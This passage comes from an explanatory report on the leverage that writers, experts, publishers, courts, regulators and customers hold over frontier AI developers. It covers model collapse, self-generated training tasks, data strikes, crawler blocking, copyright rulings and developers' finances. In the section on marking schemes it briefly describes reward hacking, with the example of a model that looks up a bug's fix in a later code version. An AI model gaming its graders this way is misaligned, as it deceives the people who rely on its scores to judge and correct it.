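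Rephrased text works best when mixed with natural text. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026) describes experiments on more than a thousand small models, in which the best mixtures were about 30 per cent rephrased. Rephrased text alone did worse than natural text. A German experiment in *From Data to Device* (2026) seems to contradict this, because a small model trained only on rephrased text did as well as models trained on better human text. But the researchers had chosen poor pages to rephrase, which left more to improve. Both experiments needed human pages to rewrite, and *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) also concludes that synthetic text must stay close to a source.

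### Model collapse

If developers train each new model on the output of the last, the models can get steadily worse. Shumailov and colleagues drew wide attention to this effect, called model collapse, in a 2024 *Nature* paper.

Suppose people have written 100 soup recipes: 90 for tomato soup, nine for leek and one for nettle. A very simple model learns only these proportions and uses them as the odds when it randomly picks a soup for each new recipe.

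1. The first model writes 100 recipes. Each has a 1 per cent chance of being for nettle soup, so the chance that none of them is equals 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent.
2. The developer throws away the human recipes and trains a second model on the new ones. If these include no nettle soup, the second model will never write a recipe for it.
3. The second model writes 100 recipes for the third, and so on. After ten rounds, nettle soup has disappeared with a probability of more than 80 per cent. Eventually only one kind of soup is left, most likely tomato.

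Now suppose that the developer keeps the human recipes and adds each new batch to the collection. The original nettle recipe stays in the training data, so no later model loses it completely. The table shows how much of the original variety is left on average under each method. Variety here means the chance that two recipes picked at random are for different soups.

| Rounds | New recipes replace old ones | New recipes join old ones |
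|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99.8% |
| 10 | 90% | 99.4% |
| 100 | 37% | 99.4% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 99.4% |

Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, found the same contrast in more realistic conditions. Errors grew with every generation when synthetic data replaced the earlier data, but soon levelled off when synthetic data was added to it. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) shows that, for a wide range of statistical models, keeping all the data limits the error to about 1.64 times what it would be with human data alone.

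*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) is more pessimistic. It finds that mixing in human data does not prevent collapse unless the synthetic share shrinks almost to nothing, and that collapse can be worse in larger models. But it compares training sets of the same size, so every synthetic example replaces a human one. It also counts a model as collapsed if it does worse than it would have with human data alone, whereas Gerstgrasser and colleagues were concerned with errors that grow without limit. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) attributes much of the dispute to such differences in definition.

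More recent work still treats human data as the safeguard against model collapse. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse is unavoidable in a simple case where synthetic data replaces all real data, but finds that keeping even 1 per cent of the real data changes the outcome. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), however, reports that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause some collapse, and that stable training needs a sufficiently high share of real data.

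Frontier developers have little reason to train the way the collapsing models did. They hold large archives of human text and can filter out bad synthetic examples, which the toy model could not do. Collapse is a good reason to keep those archives and to be careful with newer web pages that an AI may have written, but it does not show that developers need a constant supply of new human writing.

### Rewards that a computer can check

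In some subjects a computer can check whether an answer is right, for example by running code against tests or comparing the answer to a maths problem with the known solution. A training signal based on these checks is called a verifiable reward. It lets a model practise on a huge number of problems without a person marking each attempt, but people usually still have to supply the problems.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had the model supply its own. Each of their tasks consists of a program, an input and an output. Take a program that doubles a number and adds one, so that an input of 4 gives 9. The model might have to predict the output, find an input that gives 9, or work out the program from several pairs of inputs and outputs. Training repeats four steps:

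1. The model looks at some of its earlier tasks and proposes a different one.
2. A computer runs the proposed program to get the correct output. It rejects programs that crash, use certain risky functions or give different results when run twice.
3. The model tries to solve the task, and the computer checks its answers.
4. Software adjusts the weights to encourage correct answers and useful new tasks.

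To decide whether a task is useful, the model attempts it several times. If it always succeeds or always fails, the task earns nothing. Otherwise the reward is

reward for the task = 1 − share of attempts that succeed.

A task the model solves in two of eight attempts earns 0.75, and one it solves in six earns 0.25, so the model learns to set itself problems that are hard but possible.

Zhao and colleagues tried this on a small coding model with 7 billion parameters. Its average score on coding and maths tests rose from 40.2 to 50.4 per cent. Its maths score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, even though it had practised only on programming. The best comparable model, which had practised on 57,000 human-curated problems, averaged 48.6 across the coding and maths tests.

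The "zero data" in the paper's full title covers only this last stage of training. The coding model was a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, which had already learned from up to 18 trillion tokens of text and code. Llama 3.1, a model of similar size from Meta, gained much less from the method, going from 16.0 to 19.2, while training on human-curated problems took it to 20.5. The method seems to build on abilities from pretraining, and it helps less when a model starts with fewer of them.

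People also designed the rewards, the instructions and the safety filter. They still had reason to watch the results, because the Llama version occasionally produced worrying chains of reasoning. Zhao and colleagues called this an "uh-oh moment".

### Does skill in maths and code carry over?

The coding model's progress in maths shows that practice in one subject can help in another, but a computer can check the answers in both coding and maths. Much valuable work, such as advising a client or choosing which experiment to run, has no answer that a computer can check. If skill in maths and programming carried over fully to such work, developers could stop buying most expert data.

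Evidence from 2026 suggests that what a model learns from reinforcement learning on one kind of task carries over only partly to others. Forethought called this generalisation "fairly limited", though that was its author's judgement rather than an experimental result. It concluded that automating AI research might require training data for most parts of a researcher's work. One supplier told Barber and Denain that maths tasks are easy to make but improve a model's other abilities less than other kinds of task do.

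Developers' spending also suggests that frontier models still need data made by people. Developers used to buy mostly maths and programming tasks, but they now also buy office work, such as expense reports and customer records, and pay lawyers and doctors to grade answers. They would have little reason to do this if cheap maths problems taught the same skills. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), argues that demand for specialised knowledge grows as models improve. He has a commercial interest in this claim, but sales so far support it.

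Bridgewater, one of the world's largest hedge funds, provided a more direct test in June 2026. Leading models scored around 50 per cent on document-analysis tasks that the firm's own investors find trivial. Detailed instructions from its experts raised the scores, but not above 80 per cent. Bridgewater then further trained an open-weight Chinese model on examples that its experts had labelled. This model scored 84.7 per cent and cost about a fourteenth as much to run. The examples evidently contained judgement that the experts could not fully put into words. However, the result covers only one company's tasks, and that company's experts also decided which answers were right.

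*The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier* describes two further difficulties in science. A computer can check a proof, but testing a claim about a chemical or a cell often requires an experiment. Scientists also rarely publish their failed attempts and their discussions of what went wrong, so a model has few examples of how research is done.

Marking schemes can make it possible to use reinforcement learning for some of this work. A lawyer can write down what a good contract review should contain, and an AI grader can then apply the scheme to thousands of attempts. However, a model may find a way to score well without doing the task, which is called reward hacking. For example, a model asked to fix a bug might look up the solution in a later version of the code. The people Barber and Denain interviewed said that preventing reward hacking was the most important part of making a good task,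 and that it took many rounds of revision. Even in programming, tests can show that code works but not that it is well designed.

### What a developer could do without

A frontier developer that kept all its data but received nothing more from people could still pretrain capable models by repeating and rephrasing what it had. Their knowledge of events, products and discoveries would slowly become outdated, and the models would have nothing recent to look up if people also stopped publishing. The existing data is much harder to replace. Even the "zero data" experiment started from models that had learned from trillions of tokens, and no developer is known to have built a frontier model without human text.

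Existing models could take over many of the simpler demonstrations and ratings, such as writing sample answers to everyday questions or judging which of two summaries is clearer. They could also produce many of the practice problems in maths and programming. Specialists would be much harder to replace. Without them, the developer would have to guess what a good diagnosis or investment analysis looks like, and would struggle to tell whether its AI graders were right. Its later models would probably improve more slowly in specialist fields.

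Records of how customers use a model would also be hard to replace. AI models can simulate customers, but they can't show what real customers have started to want or why they gave up on an answer. A developer normally keeps getting these records as long as it has customers who agree to share them, so losing the records would usually be part of a larger problem, such as losing customers.

Forethought expects the need for human examples to decline if AI systems become good enough to do AI research. These systems might then invent learning methods that need no more examples than a person does. Human experts would also have less to teach a model that had overtaken them, so AI systems would have to create better examples than people could. Forethought thinks this requirement would slow progress but not stop it. The forecast depends on learning methods that do not exist yet, and developers are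 still buying more human expertise every year.

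## Can the people who supply data bargain with it?

Developers would find it hard to replace all the data that writers, specialists and customers supply, so if enough of those people held back, they might be able to demand something in return. *Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes three tactics they could use. In a data strike, people withhold their data or delete what a company already holds. In data poisoning, they deliberately supply false or useless data. They can also give their data to one of the company's competitors.

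Withholding data is usually legal, but it often makes the service worse for the people who do it. Poisoning data may break laws against computer misuse, and it harms other users. If the company spots the bad data, it can also delete it, and the effect is then the same as a strike. Giving data to a competitor lets people keep using the original service, and a small group can make a large difference because a model learns most from its first examples. *Can “Conscious Data Contribution” Help Users to Exert “Data Leverage” Against Technology Companies?* (Vincent and Hecht, 2021) proposed this tactic, and its simulations suggested that about 20 per cent of a service's users could bring a competitor to around 80 per cent of the best performance it could reach.

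### A simulated data strike

The best numbers on data strikes come from research on film recommendations. *Data Strikes* (Vincent, Hecht and Sen, 2019) used 1 million ratings that 6,040 people had given to 3,706 films on the website MovieLens, and a second set of 20 million ratings. For each simulated strike, the researchers picked users at random, removed all of those users' ratings and trained a recommender on the rest. Strikers could still use the site, but only as guests, so the recommender ranked films for them by average rating.

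The researchers tested the recommender on ratings it had not seen. If a user had liked six out of ten such films, the recommender had to pick six of the ten, and its score was the share of liked films it found. With everyone's data, it scored 77.4 per cent. A strike by 30 per cent of users lowered this by 0.7 points, to 76.7 per cent. A recommender with no personal data would have scored 1.4 points less than the full one, so the strike removed half of what personal data had added. When the same share of users left the site completely, the score fell to 53.9 per cent, mainly because the researchers counted every film those users would have liked as a miss.

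| A strike by 30% of users | 1 million ratings | 20 million ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Number of strikers | About 1,800 | About 41,400 |
| Benefit of personal data lost, all users | 50.2% | 37.0% |
| Benefit lost by users who did not strike | 25.4% | 4.2% |

With the larger set, most of the harm fell on the strikers themselves. The other users lost little because enough people with similar tastes remained.

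A frontier model can answer a person's questions without that person's writing, so strikers would still get answers, whereas strikers in the simulation lost their film recommendations. The 4.2 per cent is therefore a better guide than the 37 per cent to the effect of a strike against a frontier developer. The simulation also assumed that the company would retrain its model without the strikers' data, which a frontier developer would rarely have to do.

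A formula that DeepMind researchers fitted to language models in 2022 also suggests a small effect. They estimated that the part of a model's prediction error caused by limited data is roughly

411 ÷ *D*^0.28

where *D* is the number of training tokens. If 30 per cent of the text disappeared, this part would grow by a factor of (1 ÷ 0.7)^0.28, or about 1.1. For a model with a trillion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens, limited data accounts for only about a twentieth of the total error, so the total would rise by about half a per cent. This stretches the formula beyond the models that the researchers tested. It also assumes that the missing text resembles the rest, and losing most medical writing would do far more damage to a model's medical answers.

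When half of the women in the film simulations went on strike, accuracy fell about four times as much for the remaining women as for the men. People who supply something unusual, such as text in a small language or knowledge of a rare disease, may therefore have more power than one would expect from their numbers.

### Why most contributors have little power

A strike by web authors affects only text that developers have not yet collected. European and Californian law lets people ask a company to delete their personal data, but the company may keep a model already trained on it. Vincent and colleagues call this "data laundering".

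Each person's contribution is also tiny. A 100,000-word book is about 130,000 tokens, or roughly one 77-millionth of a 10-trillion-token training set. An author who keeps a book off the internet may lose readers but will not noticeably change the model.

Authors may therefore be tempted to let others strike. If thousands held out and won payments for everyone, an author who had kept publishing openly would be paid too. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that large groups often fail to pursue a shared interest for this reason, unless they can reward people for joining or penalise them for staying out. Even a strike against a single company can need a daunting number of people. According to Quartz's *Is it time for Netflix subscribers to go on strike*, a 30 per cent strike at Netflix would need about 55 million subscribers.

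Some suppliers are in a much better position than others.

| Supplier | What they can withhold | How easily a developer can replace it | How easily they can act together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web authors | New pages | Easily, from old copies and other sites | With great difficulty |
| A chatbot's users | Future conversations | Easily, unless a large share of users refuse | With great difficulty |
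| Paid experts | Their next piece of work | Often easily, but not in rare specialities | With some difficulty, as most are freelancers |
| Large publishers | New articles, private archives and legal permission | Only in part | Easily, as they are few and have lawyers |

Paid experts can stop working immediately, but networks such as Mercor's are so large that a developer can usually find someone else. American freelancers who agree on a minimum price may also break antitrust law. Wired reported in September 2025 that more than 200 contractors who rated and improved the answers of Google's AI had lost their jobs during a dispute over pay and conditions. Some believed the job cuts were retaliation.

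### Blocking the crawlers

Website owners can ask specific crawlers to stay away by listing them in a file called robots.txt, but the law does not generally force crawlers to obey. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) examined 14,000 websites that had supplied text to three public training sets and found that these requests had multiplied within a year.

| Share of text from sites that fully barred at least one major AI or archive crawler | Around spring 2023 | April 2024 |
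|---|---|---|
| All sites | About 1% | 5–7% |
| Largest sites | Under 3% | 20–33% |
| Largest news sites | 3% | Nearly 45% |

The effect on training was smaller than these figures suggest. One of the three sets, C4, consists of pages collected in April 2019, and a site that barred crawlers five years later removed nothing from the copies developers already had. Owners also restricted some developers more than others. Among C4's largest sites, those that restricted OpenAI's crawlers held 25.9 per cent of the text, compared with 13.3 per cent for Anthropic's and 4.1 per cent for Meta's. Longpre and colleagues warned that the restrictions would also hurt academic and other non-commercial researchers, who can't buy licences as easily as large companies.

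The growth has since slowed, according to earlier research that *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) reviews. The same research found a small but growing number of sites that explicitly invite AI crawlers, perhaps because their owners want chatbots to mention them. In another experiment, researchers put test files on their own servers and found that some types of crawler obeyed them much more often than others. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that 9.5 per cent of the websites it examined barred Common Crawl's crawler, and that some news sites barred every popular AI crawler except one whose owner had bought a licence.

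Cloudflare, an American company that handles traffic for more than a fifth of the web, can recognise many crawlers and refuse to send them pages. In July 2025 it began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers, and launched a trial called Pay Per Crawl that let site owners charge crawlers for each visit.

Google was the difficult case, because its crawler, Googlebot, collects pages for both search and AI training. A small site that blocks Googlebot may disappear from search results. Lee and Becker's *Your site, your rules* called this dilemma a "Faustian bargain". It announced in July 2026 that from 15 September Cloudflare would block crawlers that serve both purposes, including Apple's and Microsoft's, for every customer who had chosen to block training.

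Cloudflare softened the plan before the deadline. *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training* (Rijo, 2026) describes a new setting that lets in the three mixed crawlers but adds a request in robots.txt not to train on the pages. The setting still blocks crawlers that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon use only for training. *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google and Apple already honour such requests and that Microsoft plans to do so from early 2027. Site owners therefore depend on Google to keep its word about pages it has already collected. About 17 per cent of Cloudflare's sites block training but under 1 per cent block search, so few owners seem willing to give up visitors to keep their text out of a model.

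Charging for visits has not worked well either. Writing for Cloudflare in *Making AI search smarter*, Conroy explained that a crawler might visit a page once for an AI system that then cites it in thousands of answers, or visit it many times for one that never uses it. Cloudflare is now testing Pay Per Use, which pays site owners when their work appears in a result. Its named partners, Ceramic.ai and You.com, are search companies rather than frontier developers, and the payments cover the use of work in answering questions, not in training.

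### Licences

Large publishers have done better by negotiating directly. Cloudflare counted more than 50 major licensing agreements between publishers and AI companies in the year to mid-2026, according to IT Brief New Zealand. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's agreement with News Corp, the Journal's parent company, could be worth more than $250 million over five years. The discussion site Reddit told investors in the same year that it had signed data licences worth $203 million in total, lasting two to three years, with the money going to the company rather than to the users who wrote the posts.

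These sums are useful to the sellers but small for the buyers. At $50 million a year, the News Corp agreement would cost about half a per cent of what AI companies were spending on custom training data by late 2025. The difference in spending fits the theory, since developers already have much of a newspaper's archive but not a specialist's next piece of work.

The New York Times has combined two of the tactics that Vincent and colleagues described. It sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles without permission, and in May 2025 it licensed them to Amazon, which may train its own models on them. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon would pay $20 million to $25 million a year.

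### The Hollywood writers' strike

About 11,500 American film and television writers stopped work for 148 days in 2023, in a dispute over pay, staffing and AI. They already had a union, the Writers Guild of America, which could discipline members who kept working. Studios had a stock of finished scripts, but they would have struggled to find thousands of experienced replacements outside the union. Actors began their own strike in July, which stopped most of the remaining production.

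The writers won limits on how studios use AI. A studio may not treat text from an AI model as a writer's work in order to reduce a human writer's pay or credit. It may not require a writer to use AI, and it must tell writers if material it gives them came from a model.

The agreement did not settle whether anyone may train a model on the writers' scripts. The union only reserved the right to argue that this was unlawful. It was also bargaining with studios, not AI developers. The writers had great power over the studios, which needed their next scripts, but refusing to write would put almost no pressure on a developer that already had copies of their old ones.

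### Copyright in court

American copyright law permits some copying without the owner's consent, under a rule called fair use. Judges consider the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much of it the copier took, and the effect on the work's market. If training is fair use, an author has no legal right to refuse, and a licence is worth much less.

In June 2025, two judges in California ruled on whether AI developers can train on books without permission. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training on books was fair use but that collecting millions of pirated copies in a permanent library was not. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta, but mainly because the authors had offered too little evidence that its model harmed their sales. He thought that training without permission would often be unlawful, because a model can flood the market with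 competing books. Each decision depended on the evidence in that case, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records*.

Anthropic settled with the authors for $1.5 billion, and a judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026. Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports that authors and publishers will receive about $3,000 per book, and that they had filed claims for 91 per cent of the more than 482,000 books covered. Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) reports that it is the largest known copyright settlement in the United States, and that the judge rejected objections that it was too small. The sum is less than a tenth of Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026.

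Anthropic paid the authors because of how it had obtained their books. Under Alsup's ruling, a developer may buy a printed book, scan it and train on it without the author's permission. At $20 each, 482,000 books would cost less than $10 million. The settlement gives developers a strong reason to avoid pirate sites, but it doesn't let authors keep their books out of a model.

A later ruling was more encouraging for copyright owners. On 29 September 2026 a federal appeals court, the Third Circuit, upheld a decision against Ross Intelligence, which had used summaries of court rulings from Thomson Reuters' legal database to build a competing search tool. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*, this was the first American appeal ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants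 Worried* (Madigan, 2026), written for a group that represents copyright owners, argues that the reasoning also threatens chatbot makers. But the court stressed that Ross's tool did not generate text, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, so other judges can easily treat chatbots differently.

*Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) concluded that the question remained open in early November. The next important decision may come in New York, where Judge Sidney Stein is hearing the combined cases against OpenAI. In a brief to that court, the Copyright Alliance (2026) argues that publishers now sell licences for AI training, so a developer that takes the text for free deprives them of real income. Alsup and Chhabria both rejected this kind of argument, but the trial judge in the Ross case accepted it. If Stein also accepts it, every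 licence a publisher sells will strengthen its position in court, and the risk to developers of losing there will raise the price of the next licence.

### Did anyone win a say over safety?

Publishers have won money and sometimes credit for their work. Website owners have gained some control over new crawling, and Hollywood writers won limits on how their employers may use AI. There is no well-known case of data suppliers winning influence over how a frontier developer tests its models, when it releases them or how it watches for misuse.

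People who supply data have rarely asked for safer models. Newspapers want to be paid and illustrators want to be consulted, and neither aim requires a safer model. A licence may even make a publisher less willing to challenge a developer, because its income then depends partly on the developer's success. Data suppliers could also use their bargaining power for any purpose. Vincent and colleagues hoped that people would use it against harmful algorithms, but they also pointed out that hate groups already manipulate search results by supplying their own content.

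Paid experts would be best placed to bargain. A group of virologists could refuse to write training tasks that might help someone make a pathogen, or agree to write them only if the developer accepted outside testing. This could work in a small field where everyone knew each other, but in a larger one the developer would hire other experts.

### Can a court or regulator have a model deleted?

A deletion order would overcome the main weakness of a data strike by removing what a model had already learned. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, has obtained several such orders.

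| Company | Year | What it had done | What it had to delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everalbum, a photo app | 2021 | Misled users about face recognition and kept photos from closed accounts | The photos, and face-recognition models trained on users' pictures |
| WW International, formerly Weight Watchers | 2022 | Collected children's data without their parents' consent | The data, and any algorithms made with it |
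| Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain | 2023 | Used face recognition that wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters | The images, and any algorithms made with them |

All three companies agreed to these terms in settlements, and none of the models resembled a frontier model. But the orders show that a regulator can treat a model as the product of unlawfully used data and have it destroyed.

Copyright law offers another route, because an American court can order the destruction of infringing copies at the end of a case. The New York Times has asked for this to include OpenAI's models. Whether such an order could cover a model depends largely on whether the model counts as a copy of its training material, and two European courts reached different answers to that question in November 2025. The High Court in London held that the weights of Stability AI's image generator were not an infringing copy of Getty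 Images' photographs, because the weights did not store the photographs. A court in Munich held that OpenAI's models did contain copies of song lyrics, because short prompts were enough to make the models reproduce them. The settlement with Anthropic required the company to destroy its pirated files but not its models.

A data regulator can also act faster than a copyright court. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, partly because it saw no legal basis for collecting so much of it for training. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, then restored it about four weeks later without changing the model. By then it had added an age check, a clearer explanation of how it used data, and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training.

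Deleting a frontier model would be extremely costly for its developer, mostly because of lost sales. Repeating the training run in the earlier example, with 100,000 chips for 90 days, would cost about $650 million at $3 per chip per hour. A company with Anthropic's revenue in early 2026 would lose about $8 billion in sales if it had nothing to sell during those 90 days. A judge might therefore hesitate to order deletion, or give the developer time to train a replacement without the disputed text. The threat could still help the people suing, because a developer would pay a great deal to avoid even a small risk of such an order.

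Deletion has two serious limits as a tool of oversight. It would come too late for an open-weight model that people had already downloaded. It also depends on how the developer obtained its data, so a copyright court would have no reason to act against a dangerous model trained entirely on licensed text.

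## How long could developers go on without paying customers?

The main cost of deleting a model would be lost sales, and customers could cause the same loss by buying elsewhere. A developer could survive that loss for as long as it had savings or someone else willing to pay its bills.

### Who pays for frontier AI

Anthropic relies mainly on customers' fees. It took in $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the first half of the year. Its main customers are businesses that pay by use, and many can cut back or leave at short notice. Revenue growth slowed from 144 per cent in the second quarter to 47 per cent in the third, when price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

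OpenAI also sells to businesses, but it has a much larger consumer business, with more than 100 million people paying for ChatGPT. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the company's annualised revenue, which is recent sales scaled up to a full year, was about $50 billion at the end of November. That was roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20 per cent below the company's target, according to the report. The Journal's sources partly blamed the poor reception of GPT-6.2, but OpenAI released that model on 17 November, so its reception cannot explain why revenue was flat in October.

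OpenAI spends far more than it earns. Its operating loss last quarter was $13.5 billion, according to Landymore's *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (2026). *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), an analysis on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, reports that the company expects to use up $45 billion of cash this year, 80 per cent more than it forecast in January, and another $40 billion in 2027.

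Google and Meta can pay for AI out of advertising profits. Google's parent, Alphabet, made a profit of about $132 billion in 2025, and Meta made about $60 billion. Google could keep developing Gemini even if every paying user left. An advertiser who objected to Gemini would have to give up Google's search advertising to put any pressure on the company. At the start of 2026, however, both companies planned to spend more than their 2025 profits on data centres and other capital projects that year, with Alphabet spending at least $175 billion and Meta at least $115 billion. Both companies also borrow.

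Investors and lenders cover the costs that customers and profits do not. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had raised $141 billion before its public share sale and still had more than 90% of it. OpenAI is finding it harder to raise money. It cut the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion and had raised about $11 billion by 6 November.

Governments have so far paid for only a small part of frontier AI. In 2025 China set up a national AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan (roughly $8 billion), which is less than Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter of 2026. A determined government could afford much more. Anthropic has committed to pay $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027, which is about 7 per cent of annual US military spending.

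### How long Anthropic's savings would last

A simple estimate divides Anthropic's savings by its compute bill. On 30 September it held $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments, according to 东方财富网's *Anthropic现金及短期投资合计1319亿美元 前三季度经营现金流转正* (2026), a Chinese news report on the amended prospectus. It expects to pay about $45.8 billion for longer-term compute over the following year. With no revenue and no other costs, the money would last

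$131.9 billion ÷ $45.8 billion a year ≈ 2.9 years.

The $45.8 billion leaves out other commitments due in the same year, which bring the total to $70.7 billion. The $131.9 billion leaves out November's share sale.

Anthropic (2026) announced that buyers took 1,127 million shares at $83 each. Telecompaper's *Anthropic prices 980 million IPO shares at USD 83* reports that existing shareholders sold 23.65 million of these and kept the money. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $81.34 Billion Offering Price Trails SpaceX’s Gross Proceeds* (2026) reports that the initial batch of 980 million shares brought the company $78.84 billion before expenses. The banks that ran the sale then bought another 147 million, which added about $12 billion if they charged the same fee. In total, the company raised roughly $91 billion, not counting a private sale of shares at the same time, and its savings rose to about $223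 billion.

Anthropic's payments will also grow by about half, from $29.2 billion in 2027 to $44.4 billion in 2028, under the longer-term contracts that Cape Fear Advisors tabulated. Anthropic must also pay salaries and other running costs. Its adjusted profit in the third quarter, which excludes the cost of pay in shares and a charitable donation scheme, was 15 per cent of revenue. Compute cost $9.9 billion that quarter, so everything else must have cost about $4.6 billion, or roughly $18 billion a year.

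The table shows how each correction changes the answer. The last two rows assume that all commitments rise by half every year.

| Savings | Payments | How long the savings last |
|---|---|---|
| $131.9 billion | $45.8 billion a year | 35 months |
| $131.9 billion | $70.7 billion a year | 22 months |
| $223 billion | $70.7 billion a year | 38 months |
| $223 billion | $70.7 billion, rising by half each year | 27 months |
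| $223 billion | The same, plus $18 billion a year of other costs | 25 months |

Counting from the end of September 2026, Anthropic would run out of money in about October 2028. Without the growth in its commitments, it would last about five months longer, even with the other costs. The date could easily be earlier if Anthropic also made the estimated compute payments that its official total omits, or later if it cut staff, cancelled some contracts or rented out chips it no longer needed. Renting out chips would work well if its customers had gone to a rival that was short of compute, but badly if people had stopped buying AI altogether.

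A developer is very unlikely to lose every customer at once. Cape Fear Advisors projected that Anthropic's revenue over the year to September 2027 would be $81.7 billion if growth keeps slowing, or $193.6 billion if growth continues at the third quarter's pace. The lower figure is only about $7 billion less than the payments in the last row of the table for that year. Payments in later years are harder to cover. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, concluded that annual revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars for Anthropic to recover what it has promised to spend on compute.

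OpenAI would probably run out of money sooner. A person familiar with its finances told Forlini that it has $130 billion on its balance sheet. If OpenAI can spend all of that, the money would last a little over three years at the $40 billion a year it expects to lose in 2027. But that forecast assumes customers keep paying. If OpenAI lost its current revenue of $50 billion a year and kept spending the same amount, the money would last about 17 months.

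### Why fixed payments make customers more important

Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, calculated that Anthropic cannot cancel about 70 per cent of the $630 billion in compute deals listed in its first prospectus. A company with fixed costs like these saves little when it loses a customer, so most of the lost revenue comes out of profit.

The next table starts from Anthropic's third quarter and shows what would happen if the company then lost a fifth of its revenue. In the middle column, its compute bill shrinks in proportion to revenue. In the last column, it still has to pay the full bill. All amounts are in billions of dollars for one quarter.

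| | Third quarter of 2026 | A fifth less revenue, flexible compute | A fifth less revenue, fixed compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 17.0 | 13.6 | 13.6 |
| Compute | 9.9 | 7.9 | 9.9 |
| Other costs | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Adjusted profit | 2.5 | 1.1 | −0.9 |

If compute costs stay fixed, losing about 15 per cent of revenue would eliminate the profit. Anthropic's customers could cause such a loss just by spending less, even if none of them left. According to Rijo, the prospectus gives a "net revenue retention" of about 900 per cent, meaning existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. Those who pay by use can reduce their spending as quickly as they increased it.

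Anthropic is trying to make its income more predictable by offering lower prices to businesses that commit to a minimum over several years. By June it had about $10.8 billion in contracted revenue it had yet to earn, according to Kahn. That equals about eight weeks of sales at the third quarter's rate, while some of its compute contracts run for ten years.

Fixed costs also make it more expensive for a developer to turn customers away. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who had broken its usage policy. If the share was the same in the third quarter, turning away all of these customers would have cost Anthropic between a third and a half of its adjusted profit.

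Still, an unprofitable developer can keep going for a long time if it has large savings. A quarterly loss of $0.9 billion would use up only about 0.4% of $223 billion. If Anthropic lost a fifth of its revenue, the main effects would be on its share price and its ability to pay the much larger bills due in later years. A developer with little cash would have to cut spending or find new investors within months.

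### If developers stopped selling their best models

A developer could use its best models only for its own research. By Kahn's figures, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on compute and infrastructure for research and development in the first half of 2026, and $2.4 billion on serving customers. If it stopped serving customers, it would free about a fifth of the combined compute but lose all $16.28 billion of its revenue. Customers paid nearly seven times what it cost to serve them, and the difference more than covered the research compute, so giving them up today looks like a bad decision in purely financial terms.

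Giving up paying customers might look better to a developer that expected AI to speed up its research dramatically. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as a plan to have AI improve AI, with a warning that the company will fall behind its rivals if it doesn't. On 2 November Anthropic told investors that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. In an amendment eight days later it said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Anthropic's savings would be enough for its directors to try this if they believed that two years of such research would be worth more than the existing business. They would be taking a huge risk, because the savings would run out just as the compute bills became much larger, and competitors would have taken the customers.

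Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion from investors by spring 2025 without releasing a product. But that would have paid for less than a month of Anthropic's compute in the third quarter of 2026.

A developer is more likely to sell its older models and keep the newest one for itself, at least for some months. Customers' fees would then pay for research on a model they had never used. They could still reduce the developer's income by leaving, but if the newest model behaved dangerously, they would have no way to notice and so no reason to leave. A developer that sold no models could still earn money by selling what they produced, such as drugs or software, to customers who might not know that AI had been involved.

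Using AI systems internally weakens customers' leverage over a developer before it removes the developer's need for their money. It does not reduce the need for compute, so a developer working in secret would still have to pay its hosts every month unless it owned its data centres.

### The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026

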